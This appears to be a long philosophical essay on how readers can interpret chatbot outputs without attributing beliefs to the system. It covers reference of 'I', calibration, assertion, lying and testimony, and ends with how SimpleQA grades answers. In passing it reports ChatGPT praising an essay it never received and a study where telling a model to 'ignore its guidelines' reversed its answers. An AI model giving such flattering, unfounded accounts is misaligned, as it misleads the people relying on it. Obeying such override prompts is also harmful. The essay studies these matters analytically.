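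A reader needs to know which of two readings is right only when one is true and the other false. If nothing settles that, the sentence still has a definite truth value in the many circumstances where the readings agree, but not where they differ. This is a better description than calling the sentence meaningless, because the reader knows exactly which facts would make each reading true or false. Giving each reading a probability of 0.5 would record only that she has no reason to prefer one, not that the sentence is half true.

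She can also ask the chatbot to clarify the sentence. A colleague who had written it could tell her what he meant. The chatbot might output "AI improved solar panels at Company A and irrigation at Company B", which she can check like any other sentence. But if she asks again in a copy of the conversation, she may get the other reading. Unless she is willing to say that the chatbot meant something the first time, she has no reason to treat either answer as a report of what the original sentence meant.

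## Sentences that describe the speaker's own mind

The sentence "I believe the train is late" is true if and only if whatever "I" refers to believes that the train is late. If Ana's chatbot outputs this sentence, she cannot use the departure board to find out whether it is true, because the board only gives information about trains. The sentence could be true even if the train were on time, since beliefs can be wrong.

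A reader who takes no view on whether programs have beliefs can state this truth condition, but she can't say whether it is met. When the chatbot gave the wrong time for the last train to Toledo, Ana could call its sentence false whether she denied that the program had beliefs or took no view. But if the "I" in this sentence refers to the program, anyone who denies that programs have beliefs must call the sentence false, while Ana, if she takes no view, can't call it true or false. Someone who attributes only quasi-beliefs to the program can't either, because the sentence contains the word "believe" and not "quasi-believe".

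Ana seldom needs to know whether a chatbot's "I believe" is true. People often use the phrase to soften a statement about something else, as in "The train is, I believe, late." If she asked about the train, she wants to know whether it is late, and she can check that on the departure board. If the board shows the train on time, the chatbot gave her wrong information, but she still doesn't know whether the statement about belief was false.

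### What "I" refers to

The word "I" refers to whoever produces it, even if the speaker has forgotten her own name. This rule gives no single answer for a chatbot, because several things help to produce the word. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) lists the trained model, the process that runs it, the instance that serves one user and the single conversation. Other philosophers add a character that the program plays, and a sceptic may say the word refers to nothing.

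| What "I" refers to | "I believe the train is late" is true if and only if | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | the model believes it | The same "I" would appear in another user's conversation, where the output may be that the train is on time. |
| The program running on particular machines | the program on those machines believes it | One conversation can move between machines, and one machine can serve many conversations. |
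| An entity that lasts as long as the conversation | that entity believes it | It may not hold together well enough to believe anything. |
| A fictional character | in the story, the character believes it | The reader has to decide what belongs to the story. |
| Nothing | no condition would make it true | "I am a computer program" could not be true either. |

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out Chalmers's reasons for rejecting the first two candidates, the model and the particular machine. He rejects the model because it is an abstract object that does not change during a conversation, and because it behaves too differently in different conditions to have one coherent set of beliefs. He rejects the particular machine because a service may process one message in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California. If the third output were "I was wrong when I said the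 train was late", "I" would refer to the machine in California, which did not produce the earlier statement.

Chalmers's own candidate is a "thread", a series of running instances, each taking over the conversation record from the one before. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this kind of entity to an Amazon shopping cart. Computers around the world maintain it, but the customer has one cart and can rely on finding her things in it.

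The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversational partner is an illusion, arguing that little more than the transcript connects one processing step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the program also carries forward the results of its earlier processing. By their count, when Llama 3 70B has processed 100 tokens, its next prediction draws on 64,000 links to those earlier positions. They use this to defend a narrower candidate than Chalmers's, which is one model running in one conversation. On their view, switching models partway through would bring in a new subject.

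Their reply matters more for belief than for reference. A company can write "We apologised to you in 1995" after every employee from that year has left, and the "we" still refers to the company. Similarly, "I" could refer to a thread even if its stages shared only a transcript, though such a thread might be a poor candidate for having beliefs.

Keeling and Street (2026) defend the view that the characters LLMs simulate have minds. Birch holds that users project those minds. If Keeling and Street are right, "I believe the train is late" could be literally true of a character. If the character is only fictional, the sentence can still be true in the story, as "I believe my uncle killed my father" is true of Hamlet in the play.

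Some outputs are most naturally explained as fiction. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asked a small chatbot 25 times to write a diary entry as itself. Twenty-four of the entries described a human life, with walks by a river or a jog through a park. "I jogged through the park" is false if "I" refers to any program, but it may be true of an invented diarist.

Shanahan thinks "I" doesn't always have to refer to the same thing. He imagines a chatbot that has made a mistake and outputs "I am still learning, and our interaction will help me to improve." Any improvement would come from later training, so this "I" must refer to something that outlasts the conversation. In his other example, a user complains that the chatbot claimed to feel happiness, but it did so in a different window. The chatbot might reasonably deny this, in which case "I" must refer to something within the present conversation.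 People use "we" just as flexibly. A football supporter may mean her family when she says "we drove to the match" and her team when she says "we lost". In Shanahan's examples, the rest of the sentence helps the reader work out what "I" refers to. "I believe the train is late" contains much less information about this, so a reader may have to settle for "whatever 'I' refers to".

Developers' published rules do not settle what "I" refers to in a model's output. Hao and Ho (2026) note in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* that OpenAI's Model Spec defines the assistant only as the participant the user interacts with, and that Anthropic's constitution leaves open how Claude relates to the network that produces its outputs. Hao and Ho trained five models on short dialogues that identified "I" with one thing, such as the model's weights (its numerical settings) or the current running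 process. Before this training, the models almost never answered that an identical copy running elsewhere was "me". Versions trained to identify "I" with the weights gave that answer 70% of the time, and versions trained to identify it with the running process never did.

This shows that training can change what a chatbot outputs about itself. It does not follow that the training changed what "I" refers to. A man who comes to believe he is Napoleon still refers to himself when he says "I", which is why his claim "I am Napoleon" is false.

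The word "I" in a model's output would have a firmer referent if the model's internal activity distinguished "my" messages from other people's. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same text in a conversation as the chatbot's message, as the user's or as background instructions. In 13 of 25 models, the internal activity distinguished the chatbot's version from the others, and seven of these models also answered correctly when the researchers asked who had written it. But this distinction depends on the text's position in the conversation, even if the model did not generate the text. A user who forged a message in the chatbot's position could therefore get the output "I wrote that", which would be false if "I" referred to the program.

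### "It might rain" and "90% sure"

On standard accounts, the truth of "It might rain in Toledo this afternoon" depends on somebody's information, even though the sentence doesn't mention anybody's mind. It is true if rain is compatible with what the relevant people know, whether that means the speaker alone or the speaker and her hearers together, so a dry afternoon does not show that it was false.

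Most philosophers think that knowing something involves believing it, so a reader who sets belief aside cannot interpret a chatbot's "It might rain" in terms of what the chatbot knows. She can instead interpret it relative to a body of information that nobody has to believe. If the chatbot searched the web and retrieved a forecast with a 40% chance of rain, she can count the sentence as true relative to that forecast, which is compatible with rain. If it retrieved nothing, perhaps the only relevant information is what she typed, which rules out hardly any weather, so the sentence is true but doesn't help her. She may also judge the sentence by her own information, and reject it if she has just read that rain is impossible. Philosophers disagree about whose information counts even when a person is speaking, so the reader does best to ask what the "might" is based on.

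"I am 90% sure that the train leaves at 21:30" reports a degree of belief, and Ana has to leave open whether that report is true, as she did with "I believe". The number can still be useful to her. Suppose she collects 200 answers containing the words "90% sure". If 180 of them are right, the stated confidence matches the accuracy, and statisticians call the answers well calibrated. If only 140 (70%) are right, the answers are overconfident. She can check calibration without deciding whether the program is ever sure of anything. One wrong answer would prove little, since well-calibrated answers at 90% are wrong one time in ten.

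Good calibration would not make the report of confidence true. A machine that printed "90% sure" under every answer and was right nine times in ten would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody would think it felt sure. The label would also be little help in deciding which answers to check. The figure may also change between conversations, since a model's estimates can depend on the reasoning it produced first, as Smolin and Wilder found. If Ana asks again, "90% sure" may become "75% sure" although nothing about the train has changed.

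### Judgments of taste

A person who says "The soup is delicious" normally implies that she has tasted it, and it would be odd to add "but I haven't tried it". "The soup isn't delicious" has the same implication, but "The soup is apparently delicious" does not. Stone and Stojnić apply this to the phrase "a stunning piece" in the output about Guinzburg's essay. They hold that words like "stunning" normally express the speaker's own judgment, and that a speaker who uses them this way must be acquainted with the thing she is judging.

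There is no agreement on what would make the sentence about the essay true. It may be true only if the essay stuns the speaker. In that case it raises the same problem as "I believe the train is late", even though it doesn't contain the word "I". Stone and Stojnić do not think that ChatGPT's computations amount to aesthetic judgments, so they would not accept the sentence as true. Alternatively, it may be true if the essay meets the standards of some group, such as people who read literary essays. A literary agent could then judge the praise by reading the essay, without considering ChatGPT, and the praise might be correct by luck.

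On both readings, Guinzburg had good grounds for complaint, because the praise implied familiarity with the essay and ChatGPT had never received its text. She could establish this without knowing whether a program can experience anything. If ChatGPT had retrieved the essay, the harder question would have been whether processing a text is a way of experiencing it, and she could have left that open.

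Stone and Stojnić add that fact-checkers would miss the problem, because they follow journalism in distinguishing factual claims, which evidence can confirm or refute, from opinions, which it cannot. By that standard "a stunning piece" is an opinion, so the most flattering parts of the conversation would go unchecked. A checker could still examine what the opinion implies, starting with whether the system had received the essay.

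### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that some sentences are absurd to assert even though they could be true. One example is "It is raining, but I do not believe it". If it is raining and Ana does not believe it, the sentence is true of her. Ben can say "It is raining, but Ana does not believe it", and Ana can say the next day "It was raining, but I did not believe it", but she cannot sensibly say it of herself at the time.

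The usual explanation is that the clash comes from the act of asserting. When Ana asserts that it is raining, she represents herself as believing it, and then she denies believing it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao et al., 2026) illustrates this with Robin, a pupil whose teacher asks her to read out a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This makes sense because she read out the first half without asserting it.

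Zheng and colleagues gave 12 models sentences of this kind on 200 different matters and asked whether what Robin said made sense. Overall, the models accepted the sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than flat contradictions, as people do. Changing the context so that Robin was reading aloud raised acceptance by 53 percentage points among models that reasoned before answering and by 40 among those that did not. The same change raised acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

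Now compare two sentences that a chatbot might output:

- "Paris is the capital of France, but I do not believe that it is."
- "Paris is the capital of France, but as a language model I have no beliefs."

The sentence about not believing that Paris is the capital sounds odd even from a chatbot. "I do not believe that" normally expresses doubt about a particular claim, so the reader gets information along with a warning not to rely on it. The disclaimer about language models contains no such warning. A system with no beliefs lacks them about everything, so its lack of a belief about Paris gives the reader no special reason to doubt that Paris is the capital.

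A reader who sets belief aside therefore won't find the disclaimer absurd. She took the words about Paris to be about France and drew no conclusion about the program's beliefs, so the disclaimer doesn't contradict anything she thinks. Cappelen and Dever, who credit ChatGPT with assertions and beliefs, should find the sentence as absurd as if Ana had said it, and they would call its second half false.

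The same process produced both the chatbot's statement "Paris is the capital of France" and its disclaimer "I have no beliefs." Robin's case is different, because only the first half came from the worksheet and the comment was her own. If the sentence about Paris does not show that the program believes something, it would be strange to treat the disclaimer as the result of the program looking inside itself, even for someone who thinks that LLMs have no beliefs.

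Šekrst traced where such disclaimers come from, using models with published training texts. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a collection of 383 billion tokens assembled before chatbot transcripts were common. In the much smaller set of example dialogues that developers used to turn the model OLMo 2 into a chatbot, it occurs about 2,660 times per billion tokens. When Šekrst asked the finished chatbot "Are you conscious?", 23 of 25 answers were denials. When she told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, 19 of 25 were affirmations.

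She concludes that trained denials are no better as evidence than trained affirmations. She asked about consciousness and tested small models, with at most 1.4 billion adjustable settings, so larger chatbots may give steadier answers. But steadiness alone would not meet her objection, because developers can also train a chatbot to give the same answer every time. A reader can understand the disclaimer about beliefs without deciding whether it is true.

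### "Platform 2 or platform 3"

If a station worker tells Ana that her train leaves from platform 2 or platform 3, she will infer that he does not know which. The sentence itself means only that the train leaves from one of the two platforms. She infers his ignorance by assuming that a helpful person who knew the platform would have named it. The inference fails when the speaker has a reason to withhold the answer, as when a parent running a treasure hunt tells the children that the prize is in the garden or the attic.

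Zheng and colleagues use a formal model of this kind of reasoning, the Rational Speech Act framework. In it, a listener applies Bayes' rule, as in the calculation for "bat", to the states the speaker could be in:

P(state | words) ∝ P(state) × P(words | state)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". In an example with invented numbers, before the man speaks, Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that he knows the platform. The chance that he will say "platform 2 or platform 3" is 2% if he knows and 60% if he doesn't.

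Knows: 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016

Does not know: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

His use of "or" raises the probability that he does not know from 20% to 0.12 ÷ (0.016 + 0.12), which is about 88%.

If a chatbot outputs the same words, Ana can do a similar calculation without asking what it knows. She replaces "he knows the platform" with "the chatbot had received a timetable that lists the platform". If she has kept a record of earlier conversations, she can count how often the chatbot gave two platforms when it had such a timetable and when it didn't. With the same numbers, she would conclude there is an 88% chance that the chatbot had not received such a timetable, and she would look for a better one.

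She can also ask "Which one?" If the man on the platform immediately answered "Platform 3", she would suspect that he had known all along. She cannot conclude this from the same output by the chatbot, because the new question may have triggered another search or simply a more definite sentence.

Ana also can't safely rely on the chatbot to explain what its "or" implied. Zheng and colleagues asked models which sentences a speaker could say in various situations, and separately which situations a speaker could be in when she said a given sentence. For sentences like Moore's, the two sets of answers did not match. The models attributed a sentence to speakers in situations where they would not have chosen it when asked what the speaker could say. Ana's record of when the chatbot outputs "or" is better evidence than its explanation of the word.

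## Assertion, lying and testimony when no belief is attributed

Suppose Ana asks the man at the station's information desk when the last train to Toledo leaves, and he says, "At 21:30." She knows what would make his answer true and, if he is sincere, what he believes. He has also vouched for the time, so if it is wrong, she can go back, ask him where he got it and expect an apology. If a chatbot outputs "At 21:30" and she doesn't attribute a belief to it, she can still check the departure board, but it is unclear whether anyone has vouched for the time.

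How much she has lost depends on what assertion is. To assert something is, roughly, to put it forward as true. Philosophers have explained assertion as expressing a belief, as an act with its own rule about knowledge, and as taking on a commitment.

### Belief, knowledge and commitment

The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that the concept of assertion is tied to "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". As Mallory explains, Williams thought people can assert something sincerely only if they could have chosen to be insincere. On this account, an output is an assertion only if the system has beliefs and can decide whether to express them. Ana takes no view on whether her chatbot has beliefs, so she can't say whether it has asserted anything.

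Timothy Williamson argued in 2000 that a single rule defines assertion, which is that one must assert something only if one knows it. Someone who breaks the rule has still made an assertion, just as a footballer who handles the ball is still playing football. Whether a chatbot asserts anything therefore depends on whether the rule applies to it, not on whether it makes mistakes.

Philosophers also disagree about whether people follow this rule. Turri, in *Experimental Work on the Norms of Assertion*, concludes from evidence in several sciences that knowledge is a central norm of assertion. A preliminary study described by the University of Graz suggests a more lenient standard. Its more than 3,000 participants imagined asking at an airport counter for the gate of a flight to Paris and hearing "Gate 42". If the person at the counter said this because the flight normally left from there, participants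 considered the communication successful even when the gate was wrong. Most disliked a guess, even when it was correct. They accepted an answer from a chatbot only if it was correct. A defender of the knowledge rule can say that the person at the counter broke it but had a good excuse. The stricter standard for chatbots suggests that people judge them partly as they judge a clock, by whether it is right.

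The rule also brings in belief, since knowledge normally requires it. Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, describes believing as committing oneself to the truth of a proposition despite uncertainty, and doubts that LLMs do this. For practical purposes he still credits them with knowledge, much as people say that a text contains knowledge although texts have no beliefs. In that sense, a chatbot's answer about trains may express knowledge, but so may a printed timetable, which we don't hold to any rule about what to assert.

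Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, propose two requirements for a chatbot to come under such a rule. Its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it interacts with must be able to sanction it. They think that models which have had only their initial training on text fail the first requirement. Models that developers have trained further to be correct may meet it, but still fail the second. In a passage quoted in Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Butlin and Viebahn explain that losing credibility is bad for a person, while nothing can be bad for a system that has no interests. It is not obvious, however, that a sanction has to hurt. Complaints that lead developers to retrain a chatbot can improve its later answers, much as embarrassment might improve a person's. Butlin and Viebahn would probably see this as repair and not as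 a sanction.

Löhr treats assertion as a commitment. If a woman tells a friend that the sun is shining and it isn't, she owes an apology or an excuse to that friend, but not to the rest of the community. Liars are committed in the same way, so this account doesn't require the speaker to believe what she says. That makes it look promising for a reader who doesn't attribute belief to a chatbot. A chatbot can also do some of what a committed speaker does, such as giving reasons when a user challenges an answer, or withdrawing it.

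But someone has to answer for a commitment. Löhr argues that with chatbots people look for someone to hold responsible for a statement and find no suitable candidate, which he calls a "speech act responsibility gap". People must either broaden their notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots or conclude that chatbots don't really speak. He prefers the first option because he thinks we would otherwise have no language for what chatbots do. That seems too pessimistic, since Ana can say that the chatbot output a false sentence about the last train, and people will understand what happened.

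An apology loses more than a statement does when no one means it. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, give the example of a user who told Microsoft Copilot that one of its answers had cost him $130, without saying what the answer was about. The output was full of expressions of regret and included the words "Your trust is important to me". Magnus and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that readers can treat a chatbot's statements as make-believe assertions, because doing so directs them to facts about the world, but treating an apology this way only leads them to imagine things about the chatbot. They allow that a more capable system might apologise more profusely for graver mistakes, so that its apologies would at least indicate how serious a mistake was.

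### Chatbots as proxies for their makers

Responsibility for a chatbot's statement may lie with whoever made the chatbot. Philip Nickel argued in 2013 that responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody, and that it is absurd to hold a computer to an assertion. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel proposed in 2022 that language-generating programs perform speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them. On their view, a chatbot needs no beliefs of its own because it is a proxy for its designers, as a lawyer is for a client.

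Löhr accepts this for simple purchases. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. He rejects it for more sophisticated systems. He imagines a future Alexa that keeps learning after its owner takes it home. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food, or it says that the sun is shining when it isn't. Amazon had said when it sold the device that it would make mistakes while learning, and its engineers neither predicted nor controlled the statement about the sun. Löhr concludes that neither Amazon nor the engineers asserted that the sun was shining.

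A railway's clerk speaks for it because it put him at the desk to answer questions about trains, even though it doesn't control every word he says. So a company's lack of control over a chatbot's words doesn't settle whether the output is the company's assertion. If the railway puts a chatbot on its website for the same purpose as the clerk, the output "The last train leaves at 21:30" is plausibly the railway's assertion. This fits Butlin and Viebahn's view that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot hasn't deployed it to answer questions about trains to Toledo on the company's behalf, and usually warns users that its answers may be wrong. Whether a court would hold either company to the statement is a separate question. If Ana copies the sentence into a message to Ben, she asserts it herself.

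### The argument from cooperation

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, thinks that arguments from belief and intention are too easy to evade. An opponent can agree that assertion requires belief, call a chatbot's outputs "quasi-assertions", and insist that people learn from them in the same way. Almotahari therefore offers an argument that is compatible with LLMs having beliefs:

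1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect for the hearer.
2. Present-day LLMs are incapable of discursive respect.
3. Therefore, they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. Therefore, present-day LLMs cannot make assertions.

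Discursive respect is a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation, and to act accordingly. Almotahari imagines asking a lost-looking stranger at a train station whether he needs help. When the stranger starts to explain, Almotahari says he was just curious and wishes him luck. He understood the stranger's words but showed no respect for the stranger's goal.

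To support the second premise, Almotahari argues that this kind of respect creates an obligation. If one person makes an effort to get things right for another, the other ought to return the consideration, or she is free riding. Someone who walks off while a friend is mid-sentence owes the friend an explanation, but someone who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is answering owes it nothing. Almotahari infers that the chatbot had no discursive respect for the user, or anything that plays the same role. He suggests that it lacks a certain vulnerability, since being ignored cannot make it feel small.

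The weakest point in Almotahari's argument is the link between this vulnerability and passing on knowledge. Ana learns the train time from the clerk because he tries to get it right for her and usually succeeds. It seems irrelevant that she could hurt his feelings. Perhaps a system could have a stable disposition to get things right for its users even if no one owed it politeness. Almotahari would deny that this disposition was respect, but he would then have to show that the clerk's moral standing, and not just his disposition to get things right, helps explain how Ana comes to know the time.

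The philosophers Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller raised a similar problem in 2020. They asked why an announcement over an airport loudspeaker would be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, given that passengers learn from both in the same way. Almotahari answers that the employee is cooperating with the passengers and a present-day LLM is not, but he makes an exception for an employee who performs a "mindless task". Yet passengers learn their gate from a bored employee as easily as from an attentive one. Almotahari does not deny that people can gain knowledge from LLM outputs, only that they gain it in the way they would from an ideal conversation.

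### Lackey's teacher

People can also assert things they do not believe. In *Learning from Words* (2008), the philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes Stella, a schoolteacher who believes on religious grounds that evolutionary theory is false. Stella recognises that the scientific evidence supports the theory, and she thinks teachers have a duty to present what the evidence supports. After consulting reliable books, she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey argues that the pupils come to know this from Stella, although she neither believes nor knows it herself.

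If Stella has made a proper assertion, then asserting something does not require believing it, and the rule that people should assert only what they know is too strict. Lackey proposed a weaker rule, that people should assert only what it would be reasonable for them to believe. A defender of the knowledge rule can reply that Stella is speaking for the school or for biologists, who do know that what she says is true. Someone who gives this reply treats Stella as a proxy, but concedes that her pupils can learn from a sentence that the person saying it does not believe.

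Like Stella, an LLM can pass on what biologists have written whether or not it believes any of it. But Stella has many other beliefs that explain why her pupils can rely on her. She chose the sentence because she believes that the library's books are sound, that the evidence favours evolution, and that she shouldn't impose her faith on children. If a pupil asks how anyone could know such a thing, she can give her reasons for including it in the lesson, and if she finds a mistake in her notes, she ought to correct it in front of the class.

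A chatbot can also output reasons, possibly good ones, when a user asks for them. A reader who sets belief aside can check whether these reasons support the statement but can't assume that they explain why the chatbot produced it. Stella's case therefore shows that hearers can learn from a speaker who doesn't believe the particular statement, but not that they could learn from her in the same way if she had no beliefs at all.

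### False statements and lies

Stella says something she believes to be false, yet few people would call her a liar. *Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021) lists three features that researchers often treat as central to the ordinary concept of lying: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive the hearer. Only the second is present in Stella's case, because her statement is true and she does not wish to mislead her pupils.

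Of the features tested in an experiment that Linda Coleman and Paul Kay published in 1981, the speaker's belief that the statement was false was the strongest predictor of whether people called it a lie, and actual falsity was the weakest. When a speaker tried to deceive someone with a claim that happened to be true, 70% of participants still said she had lied.

Ana missed the last train because a chatbot gave its departure time as 21:50, when it left at 21:30. A timetable was enough to show her that the chatbot's sentence was false. To call it a lie, she would have to attribute to the chatbot a belief that the train left at some other time, and usually an intention to mislead her. An article in The Conversation argues on different grounds that ChatGPT can make false statements but cannot lie, because a liar invites someone's trust and then uses it against them, while ChatGPT cannot take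 responsibility for what it says.

Ordinary people seem quite willing to say that a robot has lied. Kneer analysed the answers of 333 US participants who read about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel. Some read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks that the manager is in her office and doesn't want anyone to disturb her, and says she is not in the hotel. In one version she is in her office, so his statement is false, and in another she has just gone out, so it is true by accident.

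| | Human Ken lied | Robot Ken lied |
|---|---|---|
| His statement was false | 92% | 92% |
| His statement was true by accident | 75% | 64% |

The difference between 75% and 64% was not statistically significant. In every version, about three quarters or more of the participants said that Ken intended to deceive the guest. When the statement was accidentally true, they said this somewhat more often of the human than of the robot. They blamed the robot about as much as the human.

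These results show that people who are told of a robot's contrary belief will apply the word "lie" to it much as they would to a person. In both the human and robot versions of the story, Kneer told participants what Ken knew and thought, which settled the question that Ana leaves open. The results therefore don't show that people would accuse a chatbot of lying whenever it gives a wrong answer. Participants also had to answer yes or no, so they could not say that the robot had lied only in a manner of speaking. Kneer cites related work in which most participants declined such an option and ascribed knowledge to artificial agents without scare quotes.

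Kneer called for replications with other scenarios and methods, but no direct replication appears to have followed. HERA's *NIHAI*, a description of Kneer's current research project, lists several studies that compare what people expect of assertions by chatbots and by humans, and the papers are still in preparation. It does not mention a repeat of the hotel experiment.

Another experiment, from 2024, suggests that the result about blame may depend on the question asked. According to Scimex's *Is it ok for robots to lie?*, 498 participants considered a robot that concealed a camera, one that pretended to feel pain, and one that told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband would soon be home. They tended to accept the lie that spared the woman's feelings but not the deceptions about what the robots could do. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) reports that people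 usually blamed third parties, such as the developers. Kneer asked only how much blame Ken deserved, so his participants had no chance to blame anyone else.

News reports often skip the question of belief. In June 2024, one said that AI models were getting better at lying "on purpose". Language Log's *AI deception?* objected that the article and the research behind it attributed communicative intentions to chatbots without seriously discussing the philosophical problems. Researchers who test models for honesty therefore have to say what they count as a model's belief.

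### Indifference to truth

A speaker can also say something without caring whether it is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this bullshit and distinguished it from lying because a liar pays attention to the truth to hide it. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the term to LLMs. They argued that calling false outputs "hallucinations" is misleading because it suggests that the system normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it, when the same process produces both its true and false sentences.

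*ChatGPT is Bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) distinguishes two sorts of bullshit. Soft bullshit is speech or text produced without concern for its truth. Hard bullshit also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. The paper argues that ChatGPT's text is at least soft bullshit, and that it might be hard bullshit if designing a program to sound like a person who cares about truth gives the program something like an intention. *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT* (Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that chatbots play a "language game of bullshit", and studies this game through statistical analysis of texts.

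Almotahari thinks that calling LLMs bullshitters may credit them with too much. A human bullshitter understands that people should say only what is true but ignores this, which is why bullshitting is so objectionable. Almotahari doubts that LLMs understand how truth should guide assertion. A parrot that says "The bank is open" doesn't care whether the bank is open, but it would be odd to accuse it of bullshitting.

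"Indifferent to truth" can also describe the process that produces a text rather than an attitude. Ana can then investigate the charge without attributing a mind, by asking whether the output would have been different if the facts had been different. A chatbot is indifferent in this sense if it outputs the same departure time whatever the timetable shows, but not, at least about departures, if it retrieves the current timetable and changes its answer when the railway reschedules the train.

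The argument that chatbots are indifferent to truth usually starts from the fact that initial training rewards prediction, not truth. But developers also train models to be correct, and Butlin and Viebahn think such training may give outputs a descriptive function. Broersen is more sceptical, arguing that chatbots do not base their outputs on the knowledge their answers display, and that more training will not change this. Even if he is right, how much an output depends on the facts will vary by system and subject, so "bullshit" is too blunt a label for everything chatbots produce.

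### Learning from an informant or an indicator

Edward Craig distinguished informants from indicators in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990). If Ben tells Ana that it is raining, he is an informant. If he comes in silently with a dripping umbrella, she can tell that it is raining, as she could from a rain gauge, so he is an indicator. Almotahari suggests that LLMs may pass on knowledge as reliable clocks do, which would make them indicators, though he thinks some forms of animal signalling might be a better comparison. Mallory compares chatbots to scientific instruments and adds that different chatbots deserve different degrees of confidence because they work in different ways.

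An output is an unusual indicator because Ana has to read it as a sentence before it can tell her anything. A wet umbrella is evidence of rain even to someone who knows no English, but "The last train leaves at 21:30" is useful to Ana only if she knows what would make it true and has some reason to think the chatbot's sentences on this subject tend to be true.

The Conversation outlines three theories of testimony, the philosophical term for learning from what other people say. Reductionists think a hearer may believe a speaker only if she has reasons to think that what he says is reliable. Non-reductionists think she may believe him unless she has a reason not to. On the assurance theory, the speaker gives her a kind of guarantee, which is her reason to believe him. If he was only guessing and happened to be right, she can still feel let down, because the guarantee was empty.

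Ana cannot use the assurance theory unless somebody takes responsibility for the output, as the railway may do for the chatbot on its website. The non-reductionist's presumption is also hard to extend to chatbots if it depends on people being generally sincere and answerable to one another. Her safest course is to look for positive reasons to trust the output, as the reductionist requires.

Suppose that, after missing her train, she switches to a chatbot that looks up the railway's current timetable. Over several months she checks 150 of its answers about departures, on different days and routes, and all are right. If it got 2% of such answers wrong, and its errors were independent of one another, the chance of a perfect record would be:

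0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

Such a record would therefore be surprising if the error rate were 2%, and more surprising if it were higher. When the chatbot next outputs "The last train leaves at 21:30", Ana has a good reason to believe it. If the sentence is true and the timetable search worked as usual, most people would say that she knows when her train leaves. Her reason does not depend on whether the chatbot is sincere. She would rely on a station clock in the same way. If the chatbot gave the wrong time one evening, she could be annoyed, but she would have no more grounds to feel betrayed than if the clock had stopped.

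A clock answers only one question, however, and the same chatbot will also answer questions about medicines and medieval history. Suppose that Ana and her friends check 1,000 answers and get these invented results:

| Subject | Answers checked | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train times | 600 | 594 | 99% |
| Museum opening hours | 300 | 285 | 95% |
| Side effects of medicines | 100 | 61 | 61% |
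| All subjects | 1,000 | 940 | 94% |

The overall figure of 94% would be a poor guide to an answer about medicines. Even the figure for medicines may not apply to a drug released last month. The record also becomes less relevant if the developer replaces the underlying model, or if Ana asks a question that suggests the answer she wants when her friends asked neutral ones.

The same difficulty arises with people, since Ben may be reliable about trains and hopeless about medicines. But Ana knows that he works for the railway and has never studied pharmacology, and if he is sincere and aware of his limits, he will tell her when he doesn't know. His sincerity therefore helps her even in subjects where she has never tested him. With a chatbot, she would need separate evidence that it outputs "I don't know" when its answer would probably have been wrong, including on unfamiliar subjects. A thermometer's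 scale shows the range of temperatures it can measure, but a chatbot may produce equally fluent sentences on subjects where it is unreliable.

A track record can therefore be enough when Ana has reason to think her question resembles those in it, but a single overall record is not enough for a system that answers questions on every subject. When she asks about a medicine and has no suitable record, she can ask for a source and open the manufacturer's leaflet. If the leaflet confirms the dose, she is relying on the manufacturer, which, unlike the chatbot, is accountable for what it prints. The chatbot has only helped her find the leaflet.

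## How tests and courts judge outputs true or false

Ana and her friends could check a thousand answers by hand. Researchers who compare models have to grade many thousands, and a judge may have to decide whether a company must pay damages over a single answer. They all need to establish what an output says before they can call it false. Whether they also need to know what the program believes depends on what they are trying to find out.

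### Grading a short answer

OpenAI built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, so that answers would be easy to grade. Each question had to have only one possible answer (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right, so they had to ask which city or which company. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched.

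One question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the men's World Cup in 2022. Suppose a model outputs just "Virgil van Dijk". The grading goes like this:

1. The reference answer is "Wout Weghorst", which two people reached independently.
2. A name on its own is neither true nor false. The grader, which is itself an LLM, has to take it as an answer to the question, and so as the claim that Virgil van Dijk scored an open-play goal in that match.
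3. The grader compares this claim with the reference answer and finds that they conflict.
4. It grades the answer "incorrect".

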